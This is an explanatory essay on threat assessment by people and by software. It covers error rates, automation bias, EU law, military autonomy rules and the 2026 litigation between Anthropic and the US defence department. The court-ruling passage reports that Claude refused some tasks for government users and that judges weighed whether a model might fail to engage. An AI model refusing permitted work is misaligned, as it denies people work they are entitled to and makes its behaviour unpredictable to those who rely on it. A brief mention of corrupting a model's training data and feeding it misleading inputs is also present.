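# Judging whether people are a threat: human-only assessment and human oversight of automated systems

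## What threat assessment is and who can carry it out

Threat assessment is the judgement of whether a particular person or group is likely to do serious harm, how soon, and what to do about it. Police make such judgements about stalkers, courts about defendants who ask for bail, psychiatric hospitals about patients who want to leave, and soldiers about drivers who do not slow down at a checkpoint. People used to do all of this work, but in many places software now picks a name out of a stream of messages, gives it a score, or sorts it into a category before any official has looked at it. Whether people should make the whole judgement themselves, and how useful a human check is when they do not, depends on which part of the work the software does and on the mistakes that people and software each tend to make.

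Much of the vocabulary of threat assessment comes from the U.S. Secret Service. *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), its guide for state and local police, distinguishes people who make a threat from people who pose one. An explicit threat is evidence, but many attackers never make one, so the agency tells police not to wait for one. The agency also says that threat assessment "is not prediction" and that its aim is to find and change what is driving someone toward violence. That is a fair description of the aim, but the work also involves estimating how likely violence is. The guide's central question is whether the person poses a risk of violence at this time, and a unit that interviews one man and closes the file on another has judged the first more likely to become violent.

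### The four steps

The Secret Service divides the work into identifying, assessing and managing. *Behavioral Threat Assessment and Management*, a toolkit from the US homeland security programme National Threat Evaluation and Reporting, adds "investigate" as a separate step. A slightly different division is better for examining what software does: noticing a person, estimating the risk, deciding, and acting. It counts investigation as part of estimating, and it splits "managing" into deciding and acting because a program can choose a response without being able to carry it out.

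In an invented case, a school's shared inbox receives an unsigned message on a Tuesday evening: "Friday is the last day anyone laughs at me." Noticing happens when a secretary reads it the next morning and takes it to the deputy head instead of deleting it as a prank. The deputy head, the school psychologist and a police officer then work out that a fifteen-year-old boy wrote it, and they talk to him, his parents and two of his teachers. They learn that classmates have mocked him for weeks, and they find no weapon and no sign of preparation. They estimate that an attack on Friday is unlikely and that the boy may well harm himself. They decide to keep the school open and the boy in it, to have the psychologist see him daily, and to meet again on Thursday night. They then act, the psychologist by ringing the family and the deputy head by dealing with the classmates.

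Any of these steps can go wrong while the others go well. The message might have sat in a spam folder. A different school with the same estimate might have closed for the day. The steps also don't always run in order. When life is in immediate danger, the Secret Service puts the police response before the assessment. It also advises units to start helping as soon as they see an opportunity, before the interviews are finished. Its units usually begin doubtful cases with a short inquiry, which either closes the case or leads to a full assessment with more interviews, records and searches.

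### Four arrangements of people and software

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a similar division for automation in general. A machine can take over acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or carrying it out, and designers can choose how far to automate each. This gives four main arrangements for threat assessment.

| Arrangement | Noticing | Estimating | Deciding | Acting |
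|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | People | People | People | People |
| Software informs a human decision | Software, people or both | Software, people or both | People | People |
| Software decides unless a human intervenes | Software | Software | Software, with a human veto | Software, or staff on its instruction |
| Software alone | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The invented school used the arrangement in the top row. Its email system delivered the message but did not flag, score or classify anybody. If a monitoring program had picked the message out of the pupils' accounts and rated it "high risk" for the deputy head to consider, the software would have informed a human decision. If the program had been set to lock the boy's account and alert the police after ten minutes unless the deputy head cancelled, it would have made the decision, subject to a veto. If nobody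 had been there to cancel, it would have acted alone.

Informing and deciding systems differ in what happens when the reviewer, the person who checks the system's output and can accept or change it, does nothing. An eight-level scale of automation that PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, reproduces from Sheridan and Verplank marks the same boundary. At level five the computer performs its chosen action if the human approves, and at level six it does so unless the human disapproves. If the reviewer is absent, or too tired or busy to respond, the action is therefore blocked at level five but goes ahead at level six.

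Giving a person only a veto over an automated system can be a deliberate and sound choice. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) recounts that the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to watch closely during a catapult launch but keep their hands off the stick, because manual correction makes a crash more likely. But a pilot finds out within seconds whether the launch has gone well, whereas a deputy head may never find out whether a pupil was dangerous.

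The boundaries are also less firm in practice than in the table. If software chooses which people to flag, no person looks at those it passes over, so the system has in effect decided their cases alone, even if a human reviews every flag. And a reviewer with full authority to overrule the system may seldom do so. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, while officers kept the final say on what happened to them. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), officers frequently followed the recommendation. The EDPS borrows the word "quasi-automation" for this and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system to treat it as if it operated autonomously, which is a sensible precaution. But it also calls Durham a classic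 case of excessive deference, and frequent agreement cannot establish that, because officers would also have agreed often with a tool that was usually right.

### Three ways of estimating risk

The estimate can come from unaided judgement, a fixed statistical formula, or a method that combines a list of known risk factors with a trained person's judgement. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* (Roychowdhury and Adshead, 2014) describes how psychiatrists use all three.

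In unaided judgement, the assessor reads the file, talks to the person and forms an opinion. This work may well have some structure, but that structure varies between assessors and even between one assessor's patients. The method is quick and lets the assessor adapt to the individual, but it is hard to check because nobody else can see which facts the assessor used or how much weight they gave each one.

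An actuarial tool is a fixed formula built from data on a group of people whose later behaviour is already known. The developers find out which measurable facts were associated with later violence and settle in advance how much each one counts. The assessor enters the facts about a person, and the total places that person in a group with a known rate of violence. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide is one such tool. Its result is the proportion of people with a given score who commit a violent act within a set number of years. A hospital cannot use it to work out whom a particular patient might attack, or whether he might do so this week. The items also do not have to make sense as causes of violence. Roychowdhury and Adshead cite the finding that men and women who had killed a female reoffended less than those who had killed a male, so a formula could count having a female victim in the killer's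 favour. They treat this as a sign of poor validity. An odd correlation can still be real, but this one gives a clinician nothing to work on.

Structured professional judgement also uses a list of risk factors, but the assessor does not combine them into a score by formula. With the HCR-20, a widely known tool for violence, the assessor gathers the person's history and rates each item as absent, partly present or present. The items have fixed definitions so that two assessors rate the same thing, and the assessor may add factors specific to the case. Unlike a formula-based method, this one then requires the assessor to explain how the factors combine and to describe what the person might do, to whom, over what period and how badly. The assessor settles on low, medium or high risk and draws up a plan only after completing these steps. Roychowdhury and Adshead prefer this method on ethical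 grounds, because the patient can see and dispute the reasoning, but they grant that it is not necessarily more accurate.

The Secret Service's approach falls between unaided and structured judgement. It gives its assessors 20 themes to explore, from stresses at home to access to weapons, but says they are not a checklist. It says it does not use risk levels or structured judgement tools itself, though local units may adopt them. Scholars of violent extremism have also largely overlooked or discarded formulas, according to *Are tools that assess risk of violent radicalization fit for purpose?*, a plan for a systematic review.

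A nurse can use an actuarial formula to score a patient with pencil and paper. This assessment is human-only in the sense that no software flags, scores or classifies the patient, but it has most of the strengths and faults of the same formula on a computer.

### Counting the errors

With any method, an assessor can flag a harmless person as a threat (a false positive) or miss a real threat (a false negative). The person flagged in a false positive loses privacy or liberty, and usually nobody else hears of it. A false negative leaves victims and often leads to an inquiry into who missed the signs.

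Roychowdhury and Adshead give a worked example of 1,000 psychiatric patients, of whom 100 go on to be violent.

| | Violent | Not violent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged as high risk | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- The base rate is the share of the people assessed who really are a threat: 100 / 1,000, or 10%.
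- Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the assessor flags: 90 / 100, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless people whom the assessor flags: 90 / 900, or 10%. (Many studies report specificity instead, which is 100% minus this figure.)
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really are a threat: 90 / 180, or 50%.

If one person in ten is a threat, an assessor that catches 90% of threats and clears 90% of harmless people is still wrong about half of the people it flags. There are so many more harmless people that the 10% wrongly flagged are as numerous as the threats caught. The rarer threats are, the larger the share of flagged people who are harmless.

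Roychowdhury and Adshead are mistaken to call the 50% figure no better than tossing a coin. A coin would flag about 500 of the patients, about 50 of them violent, for a positive predictive value of 10%. The assessor in the table does five times better, and only about one in 82 of the patients it leaves unflagged turns out to be violent. This comparison doesn't settle whether 50% is good enough to detain someone. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide here, because the assessor classifies 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly, and so would one that never flagged anybody.

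Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse because research on attackers usually starts with people who have already attacked. The U.S. Secret Service's *What is a behavioral threat assessment in school?* (2025) reports that all the student attackers studied had experienced social stressors. Social stressors therefore had a sensitivity of 100% as a warning sign in those cases. But many harmless teenagers have also been through a break-up or a falling-out with friends, and a school that flagged all of them would have a high false positive rate.

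The table also assumes that somebody eventually learns who would have been violent without intervention. Threat assessment tends to prevent anyone from learning this. If the psychologist's daily meetings stop the boy from carrying out an attack, the records will show a flagged pupil who hurt nobody, just as they would if he had never been dangerous.

### How reviewers misjudge a system's output

France's data protection authority, CNIL, warns in *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024) that human intervention in an automated system can make results worse, because people may accept the system's suggestions blindly or reject them on principle.

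Automation bias is following a system's output even when the available evidence shows that the output is wrong. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested for it with a task from border control. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces, each for two, five or ten seconds, and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. After answering each question, participants saw a simulated recognition system's verdict and answered again. The system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs, and the researchers told participants its true accuracy. People did better overall with its help, but they did worse than they had alone on the pairs it got wrong, so some must have switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one.

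Some of this was arguably rational, since the photographs were no longer on the screen and a person unsure of the answer does well to trust a system that is right 92% of the time. People may be swayed just as much by other people's decisions. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed 376 volunteers earlier decisions about pairs of faces and found that these influenced the volunteers' own judgements equally whether they were labelled as coming from a computer or a human. A school psychologist who reads a colleague's "high risk" before meeting the boy may be influenced in much the same way.

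Participants in the face-matching experiment were also less accurate, on average, than the system alone. They would have equalled it by accepting every verdict, so they must have overturned more of its correct verdicts than its wrong ones. Rejecting a system's output when it is right is called algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term to describe choosing a human forecaster over a statistical model that forecasts better. In one of its five studies, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer and estimated how well real applicants had later done. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out; others made their own forecasts, did both, or had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. Across the studies, people who had watched the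 model were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the human. The researchers attribute this to people forgiving a person's mistake more readily than the same mistake by a machine.

Their participants rejected a forecaster altogether, whereas a reviewer usually rejects one output at a time, and a single rejection is hard to interpret. If a deputy head has just apologised to one family for a false alarm and then dismisses the next alert, this may be algorithm aversion, or the deputy head may have read the pupil's message correctly. To tell which, we would need to know whether the second pupil was really a threat.

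## Deciding whether to leave the judgement to people alone

Anyone setting up threat assessment must first decide whether to use software at all. Five of the six common arguments against it show only that software should not decide a case or act as the sole filter. They still allow a program to flag a message or score a patient for a person to look into. The sixth, about surveillance, also counts against software that only picks people out for review, however carefully an official then decides. The arguments for using software have limits too. For example, having a large volume of material justifies letting a program search it, but does little to justify letting the program decide what happens to anyone.

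### Someone must be answerable

When a person loses their liberty or life because of an assessment, somebody must be able to explain the assessment and face the consequences if it was careless. Nobody can discipline, imprison or vote out a program, so some argue that people must make the assessment.

Both premises are right, but the conclusion is too broad. Someone bought the program, chose its settings and connected it to a consequence, and a court can hold that person responsible, much as it can hold a hospital responsible for a faulty pump. Whether the blame is fair depends on whether the person could have known about the error and prevented it. Blaming a deputy head achieves little if the school's program locked a pupil's account at three in the morning while she was asleep, but it is fair if she had the messages, the time and the authority to decide otherwise. This standard rules out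 software that decides alone and vetoes that nobody has time to use, but it allows software that informs a decision.

Leaving the judgement to people does not guarantee accountability either. A psychiatrist who relies on unaided judgement may be unable to show which facts influenced the conclusion, and a committee can spread the blame so widely that no member is held responsible.

It is harder to say who should be responsible for the error rate. Whoever sets the threshold, the level of estimated risk at which someone acts, also decides how many harmless people the police will stop for each attacker they catch. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) discuss this problem for military AI, drawing on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should only measure a risk, and democratic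 institutions should decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse the AI industry of taking over that decision. This is a good reason not to let a supplier choose the threshold, but it is not an argument against using software, because people can find and dispute a threshold in a program's settings more easily than the unspoken thresholds of two hundred officers.

### A person is owed judgement by a person

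Treating somebody as dangerous is a serious accusation, even if no charge follows. On this view, the accused is owed the attention of someone who can listen, understand an explanation and take responsibility for the decision, and software may not judge because it cannot do these things.

Part of the complaint is about statistics. If a man's score depends on what other men with similar records went on to do, nobody has judged him on his own conduct. But a ban on software would not end this practice. A nurse who fills in an actuarial form by hand also judges someone by what similar people did, and an officer who stops a driver for looking like "the type" does so without any form.

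The other part of the argument, about getting a hearing, is stronger. The fifteen-year-old in the school case could explain what he had meant by his message, and the psychologist could ask him a question nobody had planned. He would have no such chance with a system that decides from the record. A language model might now hold a reasonable conversation with him, but defenders of the argument can reply that he is owed an answer from someone who shares responsibility for what happens next. That is a moral claim, so better software would not make it false.

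Acting on this claim can do harm, though. Suppose that a hospital's staff wrongly detain 40 patients a year and that a program would wrongly detain 20. Insisting on human judgement would then mean 20 more wrongful detentions a year, for the sake of a form of respect that those patients might gladly have given up. One compromise is to let software clear people but require a person to decide on every detention, although no person would then review the patients the software cleared, some of whom might be dangerous. The argument is also weak where nobody would have listened to the person being judged anyway, as when a soldier has three seconds to judge an approaching car.

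### Intent depends on context

Assessors want to know what someone means to do, but the same words can come from someone joking, a suicidal teenager or an attacker. Telling them apart takes knowledge of the situation, so only people can make the assessment if automated systems can't have that knowledge.

The last premise is doubtful, and increasingly so as language models improve. A model can process three years of a pupil's messages and identify "the last day anyone laughs" as a line the whole class has been quoting. The deputy head's real advantage is that she can ask his teachers. With only a printout of the message, she might interpret it less accurately than the program.

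But software can fail badly when its surroundings change. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, warned in a 2026 report on autonomous weapons that a model trained in one environment can give confident but wrong answers in another. One of its examples is a model trained on overhead images of Houston that then has to interpret images of Russia or Germany. A human analyst making the same switch would also make mistakes, but would know that the place was unfamiliar.

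The need for context is therefore a reason to have someone gather the missing facts before a decision. It doesn't rule out using a program to suggest where to look, as long as the program passes on the surrounding conversation with the flagged line.

### An adversary can learn a fixed system

One argument for leaving the judgement to people is that they are harder to fool. If a program applies the same rule every day, a careful attacker who wants to look harmless can try one variation after another until something gets through, and whatever works on one copy of the program will work on all of them. People differ from one another and from week to week, so he cannot rehearse against them as easily.

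ARI lists several ways to attack a military model, including corrupting the data it learns from, feeding it misleading inputs, and electronic warfare. But people can be predictable too. Smugglers find out which officer waves lorries through, and they can charm, bribe or frighten an officer. Software can also select people for searches at random, which humans do badly.

The decision depends largely on whether the software replaces human attention or adds to it. Suppose that staff detect 60% of real threats, a program detects 50%, and their misses are unrelated. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. If an attacker learns to evade the program completely, the staff still have a 60% chance of detecting him. If the program had replaced the staff, he would go undetected. This assumes that the staff stay as attentive as they were before the program was introduced, and they may not. The risk of evasion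 is therefore a reason not to use software as the only filter, but it doesn't rule out using software as a second one. An insider who builds a blind spot into the system is a separate danger.

### Repression needs many willing officials

A government that wants to watch everyone needs people to do it, and some of them will refuse, leak information or deliberately work slowly. The more people it needs, the more of these people it will have to rely on. Software removes much of the need for people, so anyone who values this limit on the state has a reason to keep software out of surveillance.

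Automated screening can greatly reduce the number of analysts needed. Suppose an analyst takes an hour to review one person's movements, purchases and contacts. In a country of 50 million adults, reviewing everyone once in a year would take about 28,000 analysts, each working 1,800 hours. If a program screens everyone first and passes on one person in a thousand, 28 analysts can review the remaining 50,000 files in that time.

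Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless on its own, but he argues that AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of any person's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

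This argument applies even if people make all the decisions, because the objection is to software doing the noticing. In the example, an analyst reads every one of the 50,000 files, but the government has still searched the whole population with a staff of 28.

It is less clear how much the need for staff ever protected people. East Germany's Ministry for State Security had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of about 16 million, so a determined state could recruit one official for every 180 inhabitants. The limit on staff also protects stalkers and bombers, not only dissidents. The argument is strongest against general searches of a population and much weaker against a school that scans its own shared inbox.

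### Human slowness restrains escalation

If two armed forces each let software respond to the other, a false reading on one side could lead to a strike and a counterstrike before anybody had checked it. People take longer to respond, which gives them a chance to discover the error. On this argument, a person should check a warning before the force responds.

A delay before a weapon fires is useful only if it gives someone time to act. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds is enough for an operator to stop an attack on an obviously wrong target, but not to find out whether the men around a truck are loading rockets or furniture.

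People can also make a confrontation worse. A frightened soldier may fire on a family car that a program would have let pass. A force that waits for people to decide may also lose to one that does not, so each side has a reason to automate even if both would be safer moving slowly.

Taken literally, the argument rules out only software that acts. But software that informs people can also shorten the delay, because an officer who has to approve a hundred suggested targets in a morning can't pause for long over each one. ARI cites reports that AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran allowed strikes at a pace that human-only targeting could not have sustained.

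### What people alone may miss

The usual case for software begins with the argument that it should do the searching, because the signs of a threat may lie in more material than people can read, and people can't assess a threat they haven't seen. The US defence department started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could review. According to ARI, the software finds objects of interest much faster than analysts can. Outside the armed forces, a platform that receives a million complaints about messages a day would need nearly 800 people, each reading for seven hours, to give every complaint 20 seconds.

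This is a convincing reason to let software sort material that someone already has a duty to examine, but it has no bearing on who should decide. It also conflicts directly with the argument about repression, because both depend on the same saving in labour. It makes a large difference whose messages are sorted, since complaints concern people whom somebody has already reported, while sorting everyone's private messages means examining people whom nobody has any reason to suspect.

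A second reason to use software is that human assessors can be inconsistent. If one officer flags 5% of the people she interviews and a colleague flags 20% of a similar group, a person's treatment depends partly on which officer interviews them. That is unfair, and at least one of the officers has the rate wrong. A formula gives identical cases identical scores, but it may be consistently wrong, and training assessors to use fixed definitions can reduce disagreement without any software. Disagreement between two assessors is also useful because it identifies a case that needs a closer look, whereas copies of one program may all make the same mistake without anybody noticing. Language models are not always consistent either, and may answer differently when someone rewords the same file.

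Some attacks, such as a missile fired at a ship, may also arrive before an operator can understand the warning. Navies and armies have therefore for decades used systems such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which can engage incoming threats without a human decision on each shot. But these systems mostly respond to the paths of objects through the air, and their success at that does not show that software can judge what a person intends. Most assessments of people also leave hours or weeks to decide. When they do not, software can take a step that someone can easily reverse, such as holding a message or closing a door.

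ARI considers lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. An enemy may jam the link to a drone, which must then either act without its operator or stop its mission. If it continues, nobody can call it back from a mistake. People can reduce the risk by limiting in advance where and when the drone operates and what it may target, but they cannot respond during the mission to anything they did not foresee.

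The remaining argument is that people miss some deadly threats that software would catch, so some people will die if it isn't used. This argument is powerful when the software does catch those threats and someone can act on the extra warnings. A hospital gains nothing from flagging another violent patient if it has no treatment or supervision to offer him.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the safety standard for military AI because AI systems fail in ways that are unlike human failures and hard to predict. This is a fair objection to calling a system safe as soon as it matches people. But when the alternative is a human assessor, someone still has to compare the system with the person, and the comparison should include both how many errors each makes and what kinds.

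### Rules that settle part of the choice

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a criminal offence. Nobody may sell such a system, put it into service or use it if the assessment rests solely on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling here means evaluating someone by automated processing of personal data.

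The word "solely" refers to the evidence behind an assessment, not to whether a human is involved. A police force may not use AI to rank residents solely by their address, debts and type of car, even if an officer reads every file before acting. But the ban covers only AI systems, so an officer who produces the same ranking by hunch does not break this particular rule.

An exception covers AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a criminal activity, provided the assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to that activity. For example, if witnesses place a man near two burglaries, detectives may use AI to help them compare his movements with the times of other burglaries. Police tools that predict offending using more than a profile generally count as high-risk systems, which are lawful but need human oversight under Article 14.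 The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, so anyone relying on it should check the version in force.

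It is hard to know when a person has done enough for the decision to stop being "solely" automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when choosing whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a threat score that officials almost always follow could count as the decision, even if they have full authority to overrule it.

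Police and prosecutors come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Its Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Consent is not an exception here, but a country can pass a law allowing such decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The Court of Justice has been stricter about airline passenger data, requiring a person to review each automated match.

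The main US military rule, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, is looser. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not set one level for all weapons or require a person to approve each target. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target might satisfy it even if the weapon then picks out a particular truck.

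The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It allows such weapons, but senior officials must normally review them before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. This is department policy, which the department can change without a vote in Congress, and no US statute bans autonomous weapons in general.

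### The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department

The lack of such a statute mattered in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the defence department (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) use Claude for everything the law allows. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed background in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the usage policy for the department had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

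Anthropic gave different reasons for objecting to fully autonomous weapons and to mass surveillance. In his statement, Amodei argues that today's systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and cannot be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops. He accepts that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, and says that Anthropic offered to help improve their reliability. Better technology could therefore meet this objection. However, it would make his objection to mass surveillance more pressing, because an accurate system would give the government even more power over people.

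The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But the department would not let a supplier forbid either use. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. His under secretary, Emil Michael, later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Anthropic replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that its restrictions concerned only broad areas of use.

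The two sides were further apart than these assurances suggest. A soldier who switches on a weapon and marks an area on a map is "involved" even if the weapon then chooses its own targets, and Anthropic wanted to exclude weapons that do this. A promise to avoid illegal surveillance would not cover buying personal data, which Amodei considers legal but dangerous. Anthropic said the department's new contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on either point, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

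The department has a good argument that a private company should not settle national policy on the use of force. Khlaaf and Myers West object to technologists deciding how much risk is acceptable, and their objection applies to Anthropic as well as to companies that accept every military use. But a supplier can reasonably decline to sell its product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and the department can buy from somebody else. The public has little say in a contract or a department directive. It would have more say in a law passed by Congress, although ARI defends its proposal for a legal minimum of human involvement by arguing that it would preserve military effectiveness.

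On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two statutes, and it sued in two courts.

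The designation was itself a judgement by officials that an organisation, Anthropic, threatened national security, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not find their reasoning persuasive. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures under challenge. In it, the government assumed that Anthropic could disable or alter a model during a military operation. Anthropic had no such access, and the government later backed away from the claim.

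On 27 August 2026 the court ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes the judge as writing that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if anyone had asked. The episode shows that human-only assessment can go wrong on a basic fact, and that a hearing has practical as well as moral value.

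On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the opposite way on the other designation, by two votes to one. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that Claude had refused some tasks for government users, and that there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. It concluded that the department could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for a US company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

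Much of the difference comes from the statutes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the statute in the California case requires a bad motive, whereas the D.C. Circuit held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act does not. But the two courts also gave different weight to similar facts. The refusals by Claude that the California court described involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit majority counted refusals as evidence of risk even though Anthropic had since resolved them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

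Neither ruling decided whether software should select targets, but the Washington ruling makes it riskier for a supplier to build limits on automated decisions into its model. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials told the court this would discourage developers from adopting safeguards. The majority's concern is also legitimate, because a commander needs to know in advance what a system will refuse to do. A clear contract and thorough testing could address much of that concern without removing the limits.

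The department can currently keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, while the request was pending, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

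## Comparing the accuracy of people, software and the two together

Researchers have compared expert judgement with fixed formulas since the 1950s, and have usually found the formulas as accurate as the experts or somewhat more so. Yet outcomes have improved little in courts that give judges such formulas. This is partly because of how researchers made the comparisons, partly because many of the formulas are weak, and partly because of what judges do with them.

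### What a fair comparison needs

To compare their accuracy fairly, people and software have to judge the same cases. If a program handles routine referrals and detectives take the hard ones, the detectives will make more errors even if they are better assessors.

Whether the person and the software should have the same information depends on what the comparison is for. A researcher who gives a psychologist only the nine facts that a formula uses can find out whether the psychologist or the formula combines those facts better. A court wants to know whether a judge who has also read the police report is more accurate than the formula, since the extra material may help or distract her.

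Whoever records the outcome should not be influenced by either assessment. Many studies count rearrests, but if police watch people with high risk scores more closely, they will arrest more of them, and the score will look more accurate than it is. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) put more trust in studies of missed court dates, which do not depend on how closely police watch people.

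A miss and a false alarm also rarely do equal harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 psychiatric patients, the assessor made 10 misses and 90 false alarms, while an assessor who flagged nobody would make 100 misses. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the first assessor's errors do 10 × 10 + 90 = 190 units of harm and the second's do 1,000. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, the totals are 10 + 2 × 90 = 190 and 100, so flagging nobody is the better policy.

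### Nobody learns what a detained person would have done

Suppose that 200 defendants look identical on paper, with the same age, charge and previous convictions. The judge notices something that worries her at 100 of the hearings and detains those defendants. She releases the other 100, and police rearrest 10 of them. To know how good her judgement is, we would have to know how many of the detained defendants would have offended if released. The table shows two possibilities.

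| | 40 of the detained would have offended | 10 of the detained would have offended |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real threats among the 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 40 / 50 = 80% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 60 / 150 = 40% | 90 / 180 = 50% |

The court's records are the same in both cases, although in the first the judge has noticed something important and in the second she does no better than chance, detaining half of the threats and half of the harmless people.

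Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines whose outcome anyone sees. It can make software look better than it is. A developer might assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, and conclude that a program could safely release most of them. This assumes that nothing the judge noticed beyond the record helped predict how defendants would behave.

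A partial solution is to compare lenient and strict judges. If a court assigns cases at random, a lenient judge will release some people whom a strict colleague would have detained, and their later behaviour indicates what the strict judge's detainees might have done if released. This method provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains.

Another solution is to choose at random which cases the judge sees with a score. Suppose judges see 1,000 defendants with a score and 1,000 without. Without the score, they release 600, of whom 60 reoffend. With it, they release 620, of whom 50 reoffend. Because the groups were chosen at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released, so the judges with the score must have detained about 10 more of them. They also released 570 people who did not reoffend, instead of 540, so they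 wrongly detained about 30 fewer. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that researchers can use this design to measure the difference in errors between the two groups, even though the total number of errors in each remains unknown.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern debate in 1954 with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. The formula did at least as well in nearly all of them.

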